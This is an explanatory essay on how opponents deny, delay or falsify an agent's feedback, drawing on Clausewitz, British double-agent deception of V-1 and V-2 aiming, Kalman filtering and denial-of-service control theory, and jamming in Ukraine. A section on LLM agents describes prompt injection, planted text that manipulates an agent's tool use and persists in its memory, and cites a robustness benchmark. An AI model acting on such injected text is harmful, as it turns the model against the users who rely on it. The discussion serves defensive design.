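# Adversaries who deny, delay or falsify an agent's feedback

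## How feedback corrects errors, and how an opponent can interfere

Feedback is what an agent observes about the results of its actions and uses to choose the next ones. The agent may be a person, an army under a commander, an autopilot or a computer program. Feedback lets it succeed with a mediocre plan, because it can notice and correct errors before the damage spreads. An opponent therefore has reason to attack the agent's observations. Even an opponent who cannot stop the agent from acting may be able to block those observations, delay them until they are out of date, or forge them. Soldiers treat this as concealment and deception, control engineers as attacks on sensors, and game theorists as play under hidden information, but all of them have to ask how much of the advantage of feedback survives the interference.

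Suppose a driver has to deliver a parcel across an unfamiliar city, through a hundred junctions. She could write out all the turns beforehand and follow the list without looking at street signs. Control engineers call this open-loop action, in which the agent carries out a fixed plan without revising it. If she turns wrongly at junction 12, the remaining 88 instructions no longer apply to the streets she is on. If she reads the signs as she drives, she can notice the mistake at junction 13 and work out a new route from there. This is closed-loop action, and revising the remaining plan after new observations is called replanning.

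Some arithmetic shows how much the signs are worth. Suppose she gets each turn right 99% of the time, that mistakes at different junctions are independent, and that a single uncorrected mistake loses the parcel. On the open-loop list she arrives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is 37%. Now suppose the signs let her repair nine mistakes in ten. Only one turn in a thousand goes wrong for good, and 0.999¹⁰⁰ is 90%. In general, if p is the chance of a mistake at each step, r the share of mistakes she repairs and n the number of steps, she succeeds with probability

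(1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

Her driving is the same in both cases, with p at 1%, so the whole gain comes from r, which depends on the signs. An opponent who wants the parcel lost can therefore leave the van alone and interfere with the signs. If he stops every repair, her chance of arriving falls back to 37%. If he stops half of them, r falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and she arrives 58% of the time. On longer journeys, stopping every repair cuts her chance of arriving by a larger factor. Over a thousand junctions, she arrives 37% of the time if she repairs nine mistakes in ten, but only about once in 23,000 attempts if she repairs none.

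He can also push her success rate below the open-loop figure, so that she would do better to ignore the signs and follow the list. Suppose her real mistakes go unrepaired and forged signs also persuade her to change one correct turn in a hundred. She then has two chances to fail at each junction, and her success rate drops to 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%.

The model is crude. It assumes that repairs take no time and never cause new problems, which overstates the benefit of feedback. It also treats every unrepaired mistake as fatal, which makes many long open-loop plans look worse than they are. Real mistakes also tend to cluster. The nine-in-ten repair rate is an illustration, not a measurement of any actual agent.

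### Denial, delay and falsification

An agent receives observations through channels, which are routes such as a sensor, a spy or a software tool. An opponent can deny, delay or falsify the observations a channel carries.

Denial means stopping observations from reaching the agent, as when someone takes down the street signs. Delay means making observations arrive late or out of date. For example, a rival who runs the local traffic bulletin withholds news of a closed bridge for half an hour, and the driver hears it when she is already in the queue. Delay adds to the agent's lag, the time from an event to the agent's response, which also includes the time the agent needs to plan and act. Falsification means giving the agent observations that misstate what happened, as when someone turns a signpost so that it points down the wrong road.

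In the arithmetic above, denial and delay both lower r, because the driver either never learns of her mistake or learns of it too late to repair it. Falsification can do that and also produce the harmful corrections. It also helps the opponent because the driver may not know anything is wrong, whereas if she sees a bare pole where a sign should be, she can slow down or ask a passer-by. But an agent can notice denial only where it expects to observe something. A smoke alarm without a battery can go unnoticed, for example, because a working alarm is also silent when there is no fire.

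### Why an opponent is worse than bad luck

Engineers often model unreliable observation as noise, meaning errors that occur at random at some average rate. Rain that hides street signs causes this kind of error. A person who covers the same number of signs can do far more damage because he can choose which ones to cover.

The journey could instead have ninety easy junctions, with a 0.5% chance of a wrong turn at each, and ten hard ones, with a 5% chance at each. If the driver repairs nine in ten mistakes at every junction, she arrives 91% of the time. If rain hides the signs at ten random junctions, this falls to about 83%. If an opponent instead covers the signs at the ten hard junctions, it falls to 57%, even though the same number of signs is missing.

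An opponent can also coordinate false readings across instruments. If two instruments fail independently and each is wrong one time in ten, both are wrong only one time in a hundred, so agreement between them is good evidence. Agreement is much weaker evidence when an opponent can tamper with both, because they can make the instruments report the same falsehood whenever they choose.

Unlike rain, an opponent also reacts to the driver's corrections, each of which gives him information. If she gives up on the signs and steers by the church towers, an opponent who notices the switch may interfere with the towers too, or he may correct the signs and benefit from her refusal to read them.

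Opponents have limits that weather lacks. They must get access to the channel, spend resources on the interference and guess which junctions are hard, and a clumsy attempt reveals their presence to the agent, so a weak opponent may well do less harm than a storm. But for the same number of spoiled observations, an opponent who knows the task does at least as much harm as chance, and usually more.

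### Clausewitz on reports, friction and fog

Military theorists described unreliable observation well before control theory existed. In a short chapter in Book I of *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz discusses information, which he defines as everything a commander knows about the enemy and the enemy's country. He writes that much of this information is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful. He attributes this to fear, exaggeration and error. In his account, people believe bad news more readily than good, frightened men magnify it, and alarms rise and subside without apparent cause. He does not discuss enemy deception in the chapter.

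Clausewitz thought an officer was lucky when false reports contradicted one another, because the contradiction made him examine them more closely. In Clausewitz's view, an inexperienced officer is much worse off when each report confirms the last and adds detail, until he hastily makes a decision that soon proves foolish. False reports can agree just because the people making them share a fear, so agreement does not by itself prove that an enemy is behind them.

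His remedy was for the commander to stand firm and trust his own better judgement. A commander who is not hopeful by nature should make it a rule to lean towards hope rather than fear. In control terms, this means giving reports less weight and moving some way towards open-loop action. The advice suits the errors he describes because they have a known direction. Reports make things look worse than they are, and the commander can correct for that. It gives poor protection against a forger, who can choose the direction of the error. An enemy who knew that a commander discounted alarming reports could send reassuring ones, or let true alarms through for him to discount.

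The next chapter deals with friction, Clausewitz's word for whatever separates real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He describes a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones, then he meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and he is glad to reach any lodging at all. None of these troubles would matter much alone, but small failures compound, as they did with the hundred junctions. An army meets such troubles everywhere at once, because it consists of individuals, and even the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay.

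In the friction chapter, fog means literal weather. It keeps an army from discovering the enemy in time, a battery from firing at the right moment and a report from reaching the general. A report that fails to arrive has the same effect on the general as denial, even though nobody blocked it.

In Book II, Clausewitz listed the enemy's response and the uncertainty of information as separate reasons why war is hard to reduce to theory. The enemy is a "living reaction", and the interaction between the two sides defeats anything like a regular plan. Information is so uncertain that commanders plan in a kind of twilight, which, like "a fog or moonshine", makes things look larger and stranger than they are. He did not suggest in that passage that the enemy might be causing the uncertainty.

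The phrase "fog of war", which now means uncertainty in a commander's information whether or not an enemy caused it, does not occur in Clausewitz's *On War*. Geographical Imaginations' *The fog-horn of war* identifies the closest sentence, in which Clausewitz writes that three quarters of the factors behind action in war lie in a fog ("Nebel") of greater or lesser uncertainty. Pien van der Hoeven (2024) credits Lonsdale Hale with popularizing the phrase in an 1896 lecture at Aldershot. Later writers often paired fog with friction, using fog for mental difficulties and friction for physical ones. Eugenia Kiesling (2001) rejects this division. She reads Clausewitz as describing two forms of friction, one in the physical work of moving and fighting armies and the other in the fear, hardship and poor information that hamper a commander. The closing chapter of Book I, *Concluding Remarks, Book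 1*, supports her reading because it groups danger, exertion, information and friction together as general friction.

John Boyd, the American fighter pilot who described decision in conflict as a loop of observation, orientation, decision and action (the OODA loop), complained that Clausewitz wanted to overcome friction on his own side but never thought of magnifying it for the enemy's commanders. The former Marine officer Olivia Garard (2023) quotes this complaint from Boyd's pencilled notes in his copy of *On War* in her *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*. Garard answers that friction is a condition of fighting, which nobody can use as a weapon. She argues that an adversary can create situations that bring more of it, but most of what hinders an army would be there anyway, and a commander does better to reduce friction on his own side first.

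Garard is right about where most trouble comes from, at least in the wars Clausewitz knew. But Boyd's complaint still matters to anyone designing an agent, because the two sources of uncertainty call for different remedies. Clausewitz told officers to be guided by the law of probability, which works while the frequencies stay stable. If two scouts in three exaggerate because they are afraid, two in three will probably exaggerate next week, and the commander can allow for it. If the enemy has bribed the scouts, last month's record is a poor guide, and the enemy may even have had them report honestly for a month to build trust. Garard also restates Boyd's aim in a way that closely fits falsification. The aim is to open the widest possible gap between the adversary's model and the world without the adversary noticing and rebuilding the model.

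### Why AI agents depend on the same assumption

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts in repeated steps through software tools and reads their outputs. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how engineers build such agents, describes a cycle in which the agent collects an observation, retrieves what is relevant from its memory, proposes an action, passes it through a check, executes it and stores the outcome in memory for the next round. Small errors compound over long tasks, and the survey describes feedback mechanisms to counter this, in which the agent checks its work, reflects on failures and tries again. Such feedback is the standard reason for thinking that long tasks need not fail through accumulated error, and it accounts for the step from 37% to 90% in another setting.

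The step holds only if the feedback is informative, meaning that the agent would have observed something different had the action failed. An "upload complete" message that appears whether or not the upload worked doesn't help the agent correct errors. Xu also warns that untrusted content and prompt injection, which is text planted where an agent will read it and take it as an instruction, can manipulate an agent's use of its tools. This complicates the case for feedback, because the outputs an agent uses to correct errors are partly text that outsiders can write. Since observations go into memory, one forged output can affect many later steps, even those where every new observation is true.

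Most tests of agents reveal little about this. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, object that evaluations usually assume a "clean interface", with stable rules and reliable tools and sensors. They built a grid game in which an agent must collect three keys and leave by a door while seeing only the cells around it. Up to a fifth of those cells could be misread, up to a tenth of moves could fail, and the rules and the agent's own abilities shifted during play. Five models played fifty games at each grid size. The best result was 50% on the smallest grid, six by six, and 38% on the ten-by-ten grid. These were models of late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The game also had hidden rules and an energy budget, so the main results cannot show how much of the failure came from bad observations alone.

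Even in this game, the agents had one advantage, because the disturbances came at random or on a fixed timetable and never in response to their moves. The noise garbled cells of the map, but a separate log still recorded whether each move had succeeded or slipped. An opponent with access to the game would probably have interfered with the log first.

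## Finding which observations an opponent controls: the V-1 flying bomb

An agent's designer needs to find the channels the agent depends on before an opponent does. It helps to start with the agent's corrections rather than its sensors, listing everything the agent changes in response to results and then every channel that can prompt each change. For each channel, the designer can ask who could block, delay or falsify what it carries, and what other evidence would look different if the information were false.

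In 1944 Germany attacked London with the V-1, a small pilotless jet aircraft that carried about 850 kg of explosive and was launched mainly from ramps in northern France. To improve their aim, the Germans needed to know where the bombs came down, but British intelligence was writing many of the reports they received.

### How the Germans set the range

Nobody could steer a V-1 after launch. Gyroscopes and a magnetic compass kept it on course, while a small propeller on the nose measured the distance flown. Before launch, the crew set a counter to suit the distance and the expected wind, and every thirty turns of the propeller reduced it by one. When the counter reached zero, the mechanism locked the controls and put the bomb into a dive.

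Each flight was therefore open-loop, but a crew that learned its bombs were falling short could close the loop across the campaign by setting a higher count for the next ones.

The Germans could learn very little from where a single bomb landed. *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)* (Evans and Delaney, 2018) estimates that half the bombs fell within 12.5 km of Tower Bridge, which it takes as the aiming point. To correct the range, the Germans needed the average position of many impacts, known as the mean point of impact. They had several possible ways to estimate it.

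| Channel | What it could show | British control | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in Britain | Places and times of impacts | Complete | Photographs for places, firing logs for times |
| "Ostro", an agent in Lisbon | Impacts he claimed to have heard of | None, but the British read his messages | Photographs |
| Newspapers, through neutral countries | Hits on well-known buildings | Partial, through secrecy about impacts | Photographs |
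| Air reconnaissance | Places of damage, but not times | Partial, through fighters and guns | Repeat flights |
| Radio transmitters in some V-1s | Rough position where the signal stopped | None | Test firings over German-held ground |
| German firing logs | Launch times and range settings | None | The launch crews |

Under the Double Cross System, MI5, the British domestic security service, ran captured and defecting German spies as double agents. This gave the British control of what the Germans would have counted as several separate channels. A group called the Twenty Committee, after the Roman numeral XX, supervised what the agents sent. Its chairman, John Masterman, began to suspect in early 1941 that no genuine German agents were left in Britain. According to HistoryNet, decoded German intelligence reports had persuaded the British of this by July 1942, confirming that they controlled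 all the channels.

On 16 June 1944 the Germans asked the double agent Garbo where and when V-1s were landing, and they sent similar requests to two other double agents, Brutus and Tate. Because the British controlled all three, matching replies would have given the Germans no more evidence than a single reply.

Ostro pretended to have informants in London and made up his reports, but no opponent had planted him. The Germans accepted his accounts of V-1 impacts, and the British, who were decoding his messages, adjusted their own deception to allow for them.

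The Germans learned little from aerial reconnaissance. *Missiles* (Brader, 1991), a newsgroup post summarising the memoir of the British scientific intelligence officer R. V. Jones, reports that British defences kept German reconnaissance away from London from mid-1941 to mid-1944. When the Germans did get photographs, cloud hid part of the city, and they could not tell recent damage from old. This evidence is second-hand, but the Germans were certainly still attempting reconnaissance. Air Marshal Hill's despatch in The Gazette mentions at least one Me 410 over the London area as the attacks began, which anti-aircraft guns shot down.

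### Why the double agents reported real impacts

MI5's agents would help the enemy aim if they answered the German request accurately, but if they failed to answer, they would lose the trust that the British needed for other deceptions, including Operation Fortitude, the cover plan for the Normandy landings. False reports could also be exposed. A photograph might show an undamaged street where an agent had reported a crater, and if a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, Germany would soon learn of it from the neutral press.

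Jones found a gap in these checks. In a passage of his memoir quoted in *Double cross*, a statistical study of where V-2 rockets fell, he explains that photographs could show where a bomb had landed but never when. He also knew from experience that agents usually got places right and often got times wrong, so a wrong time would arouse little suspicion. The plot of impacts from the first 24 hours showed that the bombs were already tending to fall short, centred near Dulwich in south-east London.

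He therefore proposed that the agents report the true impact points of bombs that had flown farther than usual, but with the times of bombs that had fallen short. A German officer who matched the times against his firing log would conclude that a bomb he had suspected of falling short had reached north-west London, and if he made any correction, he would shorten the range.

Masterman, by contrast, remembered that places mattered most in the V-1 deception, because the Germans probably could not match reported times to particular bombs. In his account, times became vital only later, with the V-2. *Double cross* notes the discrepancy without resolving it. Garbo's instructions seem closer to Masterman's version, since Garbo was told to avoid giving times and to report mainly the impacts in north-west London.

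An agent can mislead by reporting only some of the impacts, even if every report is true. Suppose six bombs out of ten land 8 km short and the other four land 2 km long. The average error of the ten bombs is 4 km short. If the agent reports all four long bombs and only one of the short ones, the average error of the reported bombs is zero. Photographs of the impacts would confirm all five reports, so to catch the agent, the Germans would have needed to know about the bombs he left out.

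Moral objections nearly stopped the scheme. The War Cabinet refused to authorise a measure that would increase casualties in one area, even if it prevented more elsewhere. Sir Findlater Stewart of the Home Defence Executive started it on his own responsibility, and Churchill approved it after returning from a conference. The case for the scheme rested on population density. By Evans and Delaney's figures, the inner London boroughs north of the Thames held about 10,400 people per square kilometre in 1944, and those to the south about 6,800.

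### When the transmitters disagreed with the agents

The Germans had one channel that the British could not forge. They had fitted some V-1s with radio transmitters, which MI5 did not know about at the time. Direction-finding stations followed the signal and estimated the impact zone from where it stopped. These estimates correctly showed the bombs falling short, while the agents reported that they were flying too far.

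Jones describes a captured German map on which someone had written that the agents were particularly reliable, so there must be something wrong with the radio method. Colonel Max Wachtel, who commanded the V-1 regiment, reached the same conclusion after others assured him that the agents could be trusted.

He had some excuse, because a transmitter also went silent when a fighter shot the bomb down. According to Hill's despatch in The Gazette, fighters at first shot down about 30% of the bombs that crossed or approached the coast. Some of the radio fixes that seemed to show a bomb falling short may therefore have shown an interception.

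But the Germans decided between the two channels by reputation, and the agents owed much of their reputation to the British. It would have been better to test the radio method where no enemy could interfere. Wachtel could have launched a few transmitter-equipped bombs into German-held territory, measured on the ground where they fell, and compared those positions with the radio fixes. If the fixes proved accurate, he would have had good reason to doubt the agents. Such a test would not have been easy in the summer of 1944. *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of Basil Collier's official history of British home defence, records that Wachtel lacked even the dummy missiles he needed to test his launching sites.

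### What biased reports do to a correction

A short calculation illustrates why trusting the wrong channel matters so much. It does not reconstruct what the Germans did.

Let x be the true range error in kilometres, positive when bombs fly too far and negative when they fall short. The opponent adds a constant b to every report, so the agent sees x + b. After each round of reports the agent subtracts a fraction g of the reported error from its aim. The new error is

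x′ = x − g(x + b).

The aim stops changing only when x + b = 0, so x = −b. Each correction multiplies the distance to that point by 1 − g, so the aim keeps moving towards it for any g between 0 and 1.

Suppose the weapon is correctly aimed at first, with b = 4 km and g = 0.5. The first report shows the bombs landing 4 km long, so the crew shortens the range by 2 km. The next report shows them landing 2 km long, so the crew shortens it by another kilometre. The true error goes from zero to 2, 3 and 3.5 km short and settles at 4 km short. If the crew had ignored every report, it would have kept hitting the target.

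The corrections appear to the crew to be working, because the reported error falls from 4 km to 2 km, then to 1 km, and eventually to zero. But each correction moves the crew's aim closer to the wrong point.

Making smaller corrections slows the drift but does not change where the aim ends up. With g = 0.1, the aim is only 1.1 km off after three corrections, but it still ends up 4 km short. Collecting more reports does not help either, because averaging them removes random scatter but leaves the bias b unchanged.

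Whether biased feedback is worse than none depends on the starting error. If a weapon is landing 10 km short and the crew corrects it using these reports, it ends up only 4 km short, so even forged feedback improves its aim. If it starts 4 km short, the crew is told it is on target and changes nothing. The V-1 was probably closer to the second case, because it was falling short before the British sent any false reports.

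### How much difference the deception made

One encyclopedia credits the deception with about 25% fewer V-1 hits on the London region. The figure appears to come from Jones's memoir, but someone may have misread the share of missiles that arrived as the reduction in hits. In Brader's summary of the book, 2,340 of some 9,000 missiles launched at London reached the region, about a quarter.

In any case, the figure is hard to reconcile with the geography. Evans and Delaney, using wartime British calculations, place the mean point of impact for the main attack in Dulwich, 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge. The London region had the same area as a circle with a radius of 24.4 km, and half the bombs fell within about 12 km of the mean point. If the impacts followed a circular normal distribution, as the British records indicate, and the region is treated as a circle around Tower Bridge, moving the mean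 point from Tower Bridge to Dulwich would reduce the share landing in the region only from about 94% to 92%. The mean point would have had to move about 16 km to reduce the hits by a quarter.

It is also unclear whether the deception caused the 5.6 km error. In Collier's account of the first sustained attack, on 15 and 16 June, more than two-thirds of the 73 bombs that reached Greater London fell south of the river, before the British had settled what the agents should report. The Germans had rushed the weapon into use, and a few days earlier two-thirds of the launching sites had not fired a trial shot. British engineers estimated that the guidance system had an inherent error of about 3.5 km over a flight of 240 km. Evans and Delaney add that nobody has confirmed the aiming point from primary official sources, so part of the apparent error may come from measuring against the wrong landmark.

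They conclude that the deception did not significantly alter where the V-1s fell. They also cite German missile officers who said they never changed their aiming points during the campaign. If so, the sequence of ever-shorter shots in the calculation above never happened.

This evidence fits equally well with the deception having persuaded Wachtel to leave a faulty setting alone. Jones put the centre of the first day's bombs near Dulwich, and the average for late June to the end of August was in Dulwich too. The range would have stayed about the same whether the deception worked in this way or had no effect. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing whether Wachtel would have lengthened the range if he had believed the transmitters. The comment on the captured map suggests that somebody at least considered doing so.

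Even a full correction would probably have mattered less than the larger estimates imply. According to a later calculation, casualties might have risen by half or more if Wachtel had relied on the radio data. Evans and Delaney fitted a curve to how population density fell with distance from Tower Bridge in 1944. With that curve and the same scatter of bombs, moving the centre from Dulwich to Tower Bridge raises the average density at the points of impact by only about 8%. This figure is rough and probably too low, because the curve treats north and south London alike. V-1s killed about 6,200 people in Britain, so even an 8% rise would have meant roughly 500 more deaths.

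The claims for the V-2 deception are bolder. The V-2 was a ballistic rocket that the Germans fired at Britain from September 1944, and no gun or fighter could stop it in flight. The agents reported real impacts in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. Masterman claimed that the mean point of impact then moved east by about two miles a week for four weeks in early 1945, and ended outside the London region. The historian Christopher Andrew suggested that the deception prevented 1,300 deaths and 10,000 injuries.

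*Double cross* tests this against the recorded positions of 1,115 V-2 strikes. It objects that Masterman's average included rockets that fell on distant places such as Norwich and Southend, so it separates out a cluster of 679 strikes in and around London. It concludes that the Germans were almost certainly deceived as the British intended, but that the deception had little or no effect on where the rockets fell.

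The study's main explanation is that the V-2 was too inaccurate, with strikes landing up to 30 km from the centre of the cluster. Inaccuracy explains why the deception had little influence on which street a rocket hit, but it would not hide a large shift in the average point of impact. An average fortnight brought about 48 strikes in the cluster, enough to locate its centre with a standard error of about 1.5 km in each direction. Masterman's figure of two miles a week for four weeks amounts to a shift of 13 km. The case against him therefore has to rest on the cluster's position from one fortnight to the next, which the study also tracked, rather than on the rockets' inaccuracy.

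## Estimating how long an agent can act without feedback

Denying feedback takes less work than falsifying it, because an opponent can cut off an agent's observations without knowing what the agent believes. To keep the Germans misinformed, MI5 had to run a network of double agents and keep track of everything the Germans could check. Denial is also easier for the agent's designer to deal with, because an agent that observes nothing has only its own error, not one chosen by a forger, and the designer can often work out how fast that error grows.

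Take a robot balancing a pole on its hand. The further the pole leans, the faster it falls, so once the corrections stop, the lean multiplies by roughly the same factor a at every step. If the lean is e when the observations stop, and the robot can recover from any lean up to L, it can do without them for

ln(L/e) / ln a

steps. With a = 1.2, a lean of 1° takes between twelve and thirteen steps to reach 10°. A better sensor that halves the lean at the start adds only about four steps. Halving the growth, from 20% a step to 10%, raises the allowance from twelve full steps to twenty-four.

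Many errors do not grow. A parked car stays where it is, and if a is below 1, the error dies away on its own. In these cases the agent can go without feedback indefinitely, as long as nothing else in its surroundings changes.

### When observations go missing at random

Bad reception usually blocks only some of the observations. Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), worked out how many an agent needs. They studied the Kalman filter, a standard method that predicts a changing quantity from a model and corrects the prediction with each noisy measurement. In their version, each measurement arrives with probability q, whatever happened to the one before. For a single quantity whose error multiplies by a when unobserved, with a above 1, the expected squared error stays bounded only if

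q > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.2 the threshold is about 31%, so the filter can lose more than two measurements in three.

The formula comes from comparing how fast the error grows during a run of lost measurements with how fast the probability of such a run falls as it gets longer. Each measurement that arrives cuts the error back to roughly the size of the measurement's own noise. Each loss multiplies the squared error by a², so a run of k losses multiplies it by a²ᵏ. Such a run has probability (1 − q)ᵏ, and the product of the two is ((1 − q)a²)ᵏ. If (1 − q)a² is below 1, long runs are rare enough that they add little to the average squared error. If it is above 1, each longer run adds more than the last, and the average grows without limit.

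Sinopoli and colleagues also simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25, for which the threshold is 36%. The error grew dramatically when 30% of the measurements arrived, but not when 40% did. For systems with several interacting quantities, the fastest-growing one sets a minimum for the threshold, and the true value can be higher.

An agent's average error can be bounded but still far too large for the task, or unbounded without being large at every step. With a = 1.2, the error grows tenfold after thirteen losses in a row. If half the measurements arrive, the last thirteen are all missing at about one step in 8,200. If a quarter arrive, which is below the threshold, this happens at only 2.4% of steps. Kar, Sinopoli and Moura (2009), in a second paper called *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, proved that the spread of the error settles into a stable pattern below the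 threshold, even though its mean is infinite. The threshold also depends on what the designer averages. According to *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009), the expected size of the error, without squaring, stays bounded if more than 1 − 1/a of the measurements arrive, which is 17% here.

A designer who knows how much error the task can tolerate will get more use from the measure proposed in *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010). It is the probability that the filter's uncertainty stays below a chosen limit.

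### Why a jammer does more harm at the same loss rate

All of this assumes that losses are independent. An opponent who can block thirty observations in a hundred leaves the agent with 70%, more than twice what the formula requires when a = 1.2. If the thirty losses fall at random, the longest run will usually be three or four, and the error roughly doubles before the next observation corrects it. An opponent who blocks thirty in a row multiplies the error by 1.2³⁰, or about 237.

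An average loss rate can mislead even when no adversary times the losses. Suppose a radio link works 90% of the time, but each outage has a 0.8 probability of continuing at the next step. If the squared error grows by a factor of 1.44 at each step without feedback, the product 0.8 × 1.44 is 1.15. Since this is above 1, the expected squared error grows without limit, even though nine in ten observations arrive. The designer therefore needs to know how long outages last, and to account for an opponent who can prolong them.

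In *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, De Persis and Tesi (2013) assumed a limit on how much jamming an attacker could do but nothing about the attacker's strategy. They did not model the jamming as random loss.

### How much jamming a controller can survive

Their fullest result, in De Persis and Tesi's *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service* (2015), concerns a controller that reads sensors and sends commands over a network that an attacker can block in both directions at once.

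In simple form, suppose the error shrinks at rate α while the controller has contact and grows at rate β while the attacker is jamming. If he jams a share f of the time, the logarithm of the error changes on average by βf − α(1 − f) per unit of time. The error shrinks in the long run only if this is negative, which means

f < α/(α + β).

If the error grows four times as fast as it shrinks, the controller can tolerate jamming for up to a fifth of the time. The order of the outages doesn't affect the long-run trend, so the limit holds even if the opponent chooses when to jam.

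But he can do a lot of damage with very little jamming if he times it well. A controller that tries to communicate once a second is helpless against a pulse of a hundredth of a second at each attempt, even though he is jamming only 1% of the time. De Persis and Tesi therefore also limit how often jamming can start. Let m be the average time between starts, and d the longest time the controller waits between attempts during jamming. Their condition becomes

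f + d/m < α/(α + β).

The extra term arises because the controller regains contact only at its next attempt after the jamming stops, so each burst can keep it out of contact for up to d longer. If the limit is again a fifth and jamming takes up a tenth of the time, a controller that tries once a second can tolerate less than one burst every ten seconds on average. If it tries ten times a second during jamming, it can tolerate nearly one burst a second.

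Faster retries are therefore an easy defence, and the 2015 paper recommends them. A later review, *Resilient Control Under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2021), adds that frequent transmission can congest a shared network, and that randomly timed attempts are harder for an attacker to predict.

The condition guarantees eventual recovery even with an extra outage of any fixed length along the way. It assumes that the controller can bring the system back from any distance, so a thirty-step outage could multiply the error by 237 and still satisfy it, though the pole would have hit the floor. A designer therefore has to check the longest likely outage against the step allowance, as well as the long-run share.

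The theoretical limit can also be much too cautious. In the 2015 paper's example, an unstable system with two variables, the theoretical limit on jamming was about 3% of the time with one controller and about 10% with another. In a simulation, the system with the second controller survived being jammed for about 42% of the time. That jamming was random, so the simulation does not show that the system would survive the same amount of jamming from an attacker trying to break it.

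How long an agent can act without feedback depends heavily on what its controller does during an outage. The controller can repeat its last command or send none, and *Finite-Time Stability Under Denial of Service* (2020) allows for either. De Persis and Tesi's 2021 review describes a better method, in which the controller runs a model of the system, acts on the model's predictions and resets the model whenever a measurement arrives. With a perfect model, no disturbances and sensors that measure everything, one measurement would be enough. Disturbances make the predictions drift, but a good model still lowers β. If it cuts β from four times α to the same as α, the tolerable share of jamming rises from a fifth to a half.

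### Satellite-guided weapons in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested this kind of model on a large scale. Many guided weapons combine GPS with inertial navigation, which estimates the weapon's position by adding up its measured accelerations and rotations. Jamming can block GPS but not the inertial sensors.

The American Excalibur artillery shell uses both. DOT&E (2014), the US Defense Department's test office, described it as accurate to within ten metres. TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* relays a Washington Post report on confidential Ukrainian assessments, which found that more than half the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10% did some months later. Ukraine then stopped using them, according to the Post's article, reprinted in the Sun Journal.

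Ukraine had an interest in these figures because it was asking Washington for upgrades, but other evidence supports the general claim. The New York Times saw one of the Ukrainian reports, and two artillery commanders confirmed in its article, which The Japan Times (2024) reprinted, that the military had stopped using the weapons. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* cites leaked American documents suggesting that jamming also affected JDAMs, which are guidance kits for ordinary bombs, and the United States had little reason to invent faults in its own weapons. But jamming may not explain the whole fall. The Kyiv Post suggests that hurried crews may have skipped preparation steps, and notes that some guided munitions that did not use GPS had also become less effective.

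Inertial navigation did not keep the Excalibur accurate, and a simple calculation shows how it can fall short. Suppose an accelerometer reads 0.01 m/s² too high (an illustrative figure, not one for the Excalibur's sensors). After t seconds, the estimated position is off by ½ × 0.01 × t² metres, which is half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The estimate stays within ten metres for about 45 seconds. Because the position error grows with the square of time, doubling those 45 seconds requires an accelerometer with a quarter of the error.

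The Ukrainians found out that their shells were missing their targets because people watched the impacts, which GPS jamming did not prevent. But an agent that cannot observe its results also has trouble learning which of its methods have stopped working.

### Radio drones and their replacements

Jamming threatens small drones differently. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers by live video from its camera, so the radio link carries both observations and commands, as in De Persis and Tesi's model. ThePrint's *From Turkey-made Bayraktars to fibre-optic FPVs* (2026) reports that Russian jamming had made large parts of the front near Chasiv Yar hazardous for conventional drones, but gives no figure for losses there.

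Both armies responded with drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot, which leaves no radio link to jam. According to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, published in February 2026, Russia first used them at scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region. The drones could strike at more than 30 km and helped force a Ukrainian withdrawal in March 2025. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, an unusually poor ratio. That figure doesn't show how much the unjammable link contributed, because the Ukrainians depended on a single supply road, and any drone that could reach the road would have found their trucks easily.

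The fibre was cheap until 2026. Fakti.bg's *Optical-fiber cables for drones have become seven times more expensive*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the price has risen since the spring from about $4 to nearly $30 per kilometre, as drone makers compete with data centres for supplies. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* is based on the same article. The Kyiv Independent and Soha's *Starlink rẻ hơn cáp quang điều khiển máy bay không người lái* (2026) give other prices.

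| Equipment | Price | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drone | From $350 | The Kyiv Independent |
| Fibre for a 30 km flight | Nearly $1,000 | Founder of TAF Industries, a Ukrainian drone maker, in UA.News |
| Fibre for a 35 km flight | About $690 | Oleksiy Babenko, head of a Ukrainian drone maker, in Soha |
| Spool of 50 km | About $2,500, up from $300 | The Kyiv Independent |
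| Starlink satellite terminal | About $300 | UA.News |
| Starlink satellite terminal | About $414 | Babenko, in Soha |

The fibre prices range from about $20 to $50 per kilometre, probably partly because of differences in date and fibre quality. The two drone makers buy fibre and sell drones, so they have a reason to stress how much their costs have risen.

It is hard to tell how much each side now depends on fibre-optic drones. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) estimates that they make up 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones, but The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine relies on them far less than Russia does.

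An opponent can still break a fibre-optic link by physical means. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* (2026) mentions cutting the cable and killing the pilot. It also describes a Ukrainian gun turret that finds and tracks incoming drones by itself and fires when an operator approves. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov claims that more than ten units have the turret and that it can destroy fibre-optic drones, but he is promoting his own government's programme.

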